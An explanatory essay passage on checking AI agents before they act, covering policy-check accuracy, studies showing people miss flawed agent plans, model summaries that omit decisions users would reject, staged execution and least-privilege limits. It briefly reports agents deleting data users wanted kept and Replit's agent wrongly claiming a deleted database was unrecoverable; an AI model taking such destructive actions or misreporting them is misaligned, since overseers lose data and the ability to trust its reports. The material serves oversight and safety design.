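The improvement on web pages is large, but those attacks cause immediate harm, and there is much less evidence on delayed harm. The published percentages correspond to 44 desktop tasks with delayed risks. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them without the check and in all 44 with it. A simple written warning to behave safely also led the agent to follow the policies in all 44, but it then completed only one task. Chen and colleagues report that their agent completed 35% of these tasks, though their other figures imply about 25%. Either way, both methods prevented every violation, and the check's advantage over the warning is that the agent completed more tasks safely.

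The check also wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions when it labelled individual actions on recorded web tasks. Its overall accuracy was 90.6%, barely above the 89.5% of the best check that considered only the current situation. A language model decided whether the agent had followed the policies, so some of these differences may reflect that model's errors.

These checks have to run before every action, so the amount of computation they need matters. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses a much smaller network that keeps a running estimate of risk as the agent works. Like Bengio's proposed harm estimates, all of these systems need someone to define the harm first. A policy against losing customer orders would catch the retailer's first side effect, but it would not keep the repair firm's customers from losing their warranties.

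### Asking people to approve a plan

People can object to harms that no policy mentions, but only if they notice them. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the plans, and some could supervise each step as the agent carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws. The researchers asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

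On the correct plans, 75% to 97% of participants gave the right answer, depending on the task and on what they could control, but only 3% to 27% did on the flawed plans. Across all six plans, participants were right half the time on average, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because He and colleagues counted any plan with less than a perfect rating as one that people should distrust. The credit card plan had a middling rating, but it led to the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency plan is better evidence. It put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The unedited plan never succeeded, yet no more than 20% of the participants who couldn't edit it said they distrusted it.

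Letting people edit the currency plan raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made the three plans that were already correct worse, and average plan quality fell slightly.

Approving a plan also leaves many decisions open. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded at most 6% of the time when nobody supervised the individual steps, compared with 22% to 23% when participants could correct each step.

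The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A current model would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The flawed plans were also for the three riskiest tasks, so the study can't fully separate the effect of flaws from the effect of risk. But participants knew that their job was to assess the plans, unlike the coding-agent users who clicked yes out of habit.

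*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, found that a language model's explanations made people more accurate at judging its plans but had little effect on trust. Neither study showed people a forecast of a plan's effects. The shopping experiments indirectly support doing so, because people lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant once they learned what they had bought. But they learned a definite fact after deciding, whereas a forecast is uncertain and may be incomplete.

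A direct test could divide people into three groups. One would see only the plan, one would see the plan with an accurate forecast, and one would see the plan with a forecast that omits the worst effect. If the third group approved more bad plans than the first, the incomplete forecast would have discouraged them from looking for problems themselves.

Somebody also has to decide which effects to show, because few people will read hundreds. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether models can pick out the decisions that a user would want to check. They took 100 real coding sessions and cut each record just before the user objected to something. In one kind of case, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. Given the plain record, eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 at identifying the decision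 that the user objected to. Organising the record by what the agent was asked, did and reported improved seven of the eight scores, but the best was still only 0.52. A summary written by one of these models could easily leave out a decision that the user would have rejected.

### Limiting the damage

The retailer's revised plan passes every review unless the manager happens to remember the repair firm. Its remaining cost depends on how the agent carries it out. If the agent marks the duplicates as inactive and the retailer keeps them for a year, the first customer whom the firm turns away costs $400. Once the retailer traces the complaint, it can restore the old numbers before the other 24 customers need them. The plan is then worth

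3,000 − 400 = +2,600

instead of −7,000, and nobody had to foresee the problem.

Staged execution means carrying out a small part of the plan and waiting before doing the rest. If the agent starts with 200 of the 2,000 records, chosen at random, there is a 93% chance that they include at least one of the 25 customers. But those customers will need repairs at different times. If the repairs are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a problem appears within one month is

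1 − (1 − 0.1 × 1/12)²⁵ = 19%

and after six months it is 72%. Staging works well for harm that appears quickly, such as a crash, and poorly for harm that takes most of a year. A quiet month after the first 200 deletions would be weak evidence that the other 1,800 are safe.

Limits on an agent's scope don't require waiting. The retailer can give the agent permission to mark records as inactive but not to delete them, or to change at most 200 records a day. Security engineers call the general principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. These limits hold even if the agent's forecast is wrong, the manager isn't paying attention or the agent knowingly does something harmful.

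All three measures have drawbacks. Old records take up space, and keeping personal data for longer is itself a risk. Small batches delay the savings. Some actions, such as sending an email or revealing a password, have no reversible version. A company can hold an email for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, but can't undo it once it is sent. Careful human review is most valuable for actions like these, and reviewers have fewer of them to check if the agent does everything else reversibly.

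Deciding which actions are reversible also requires prediction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis could list the irreversible actions in advance because the agent had only about 15 tools. An agent with full control of a computer has far more options, and some are harder to undo than they seem. Upgrading Python, for example, can stop other programs from working. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake when it said that a deleted database could not be recovered.

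Zhu and Cai argue that an agent's authority should grow in stages, from making recommendations to taking reversible actions with approval and then to changing things directly. They would widen it only with evidence that people can detect failures, recover safely and keep control. They present this as a guiding principle, and no experiment has compared it with other ways of giving agents authority. They also warn that much of the evidence about agents comes from environments that researchers can reset, and that a button for taking over from an agent doesn't prove that anyone can use it effectively.

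The retailer could test this before it gives the agent access to the real records. It could have the agent deactivate 20 invented customers without warning the support team, then measure how long it takes someone to notice and restore them.
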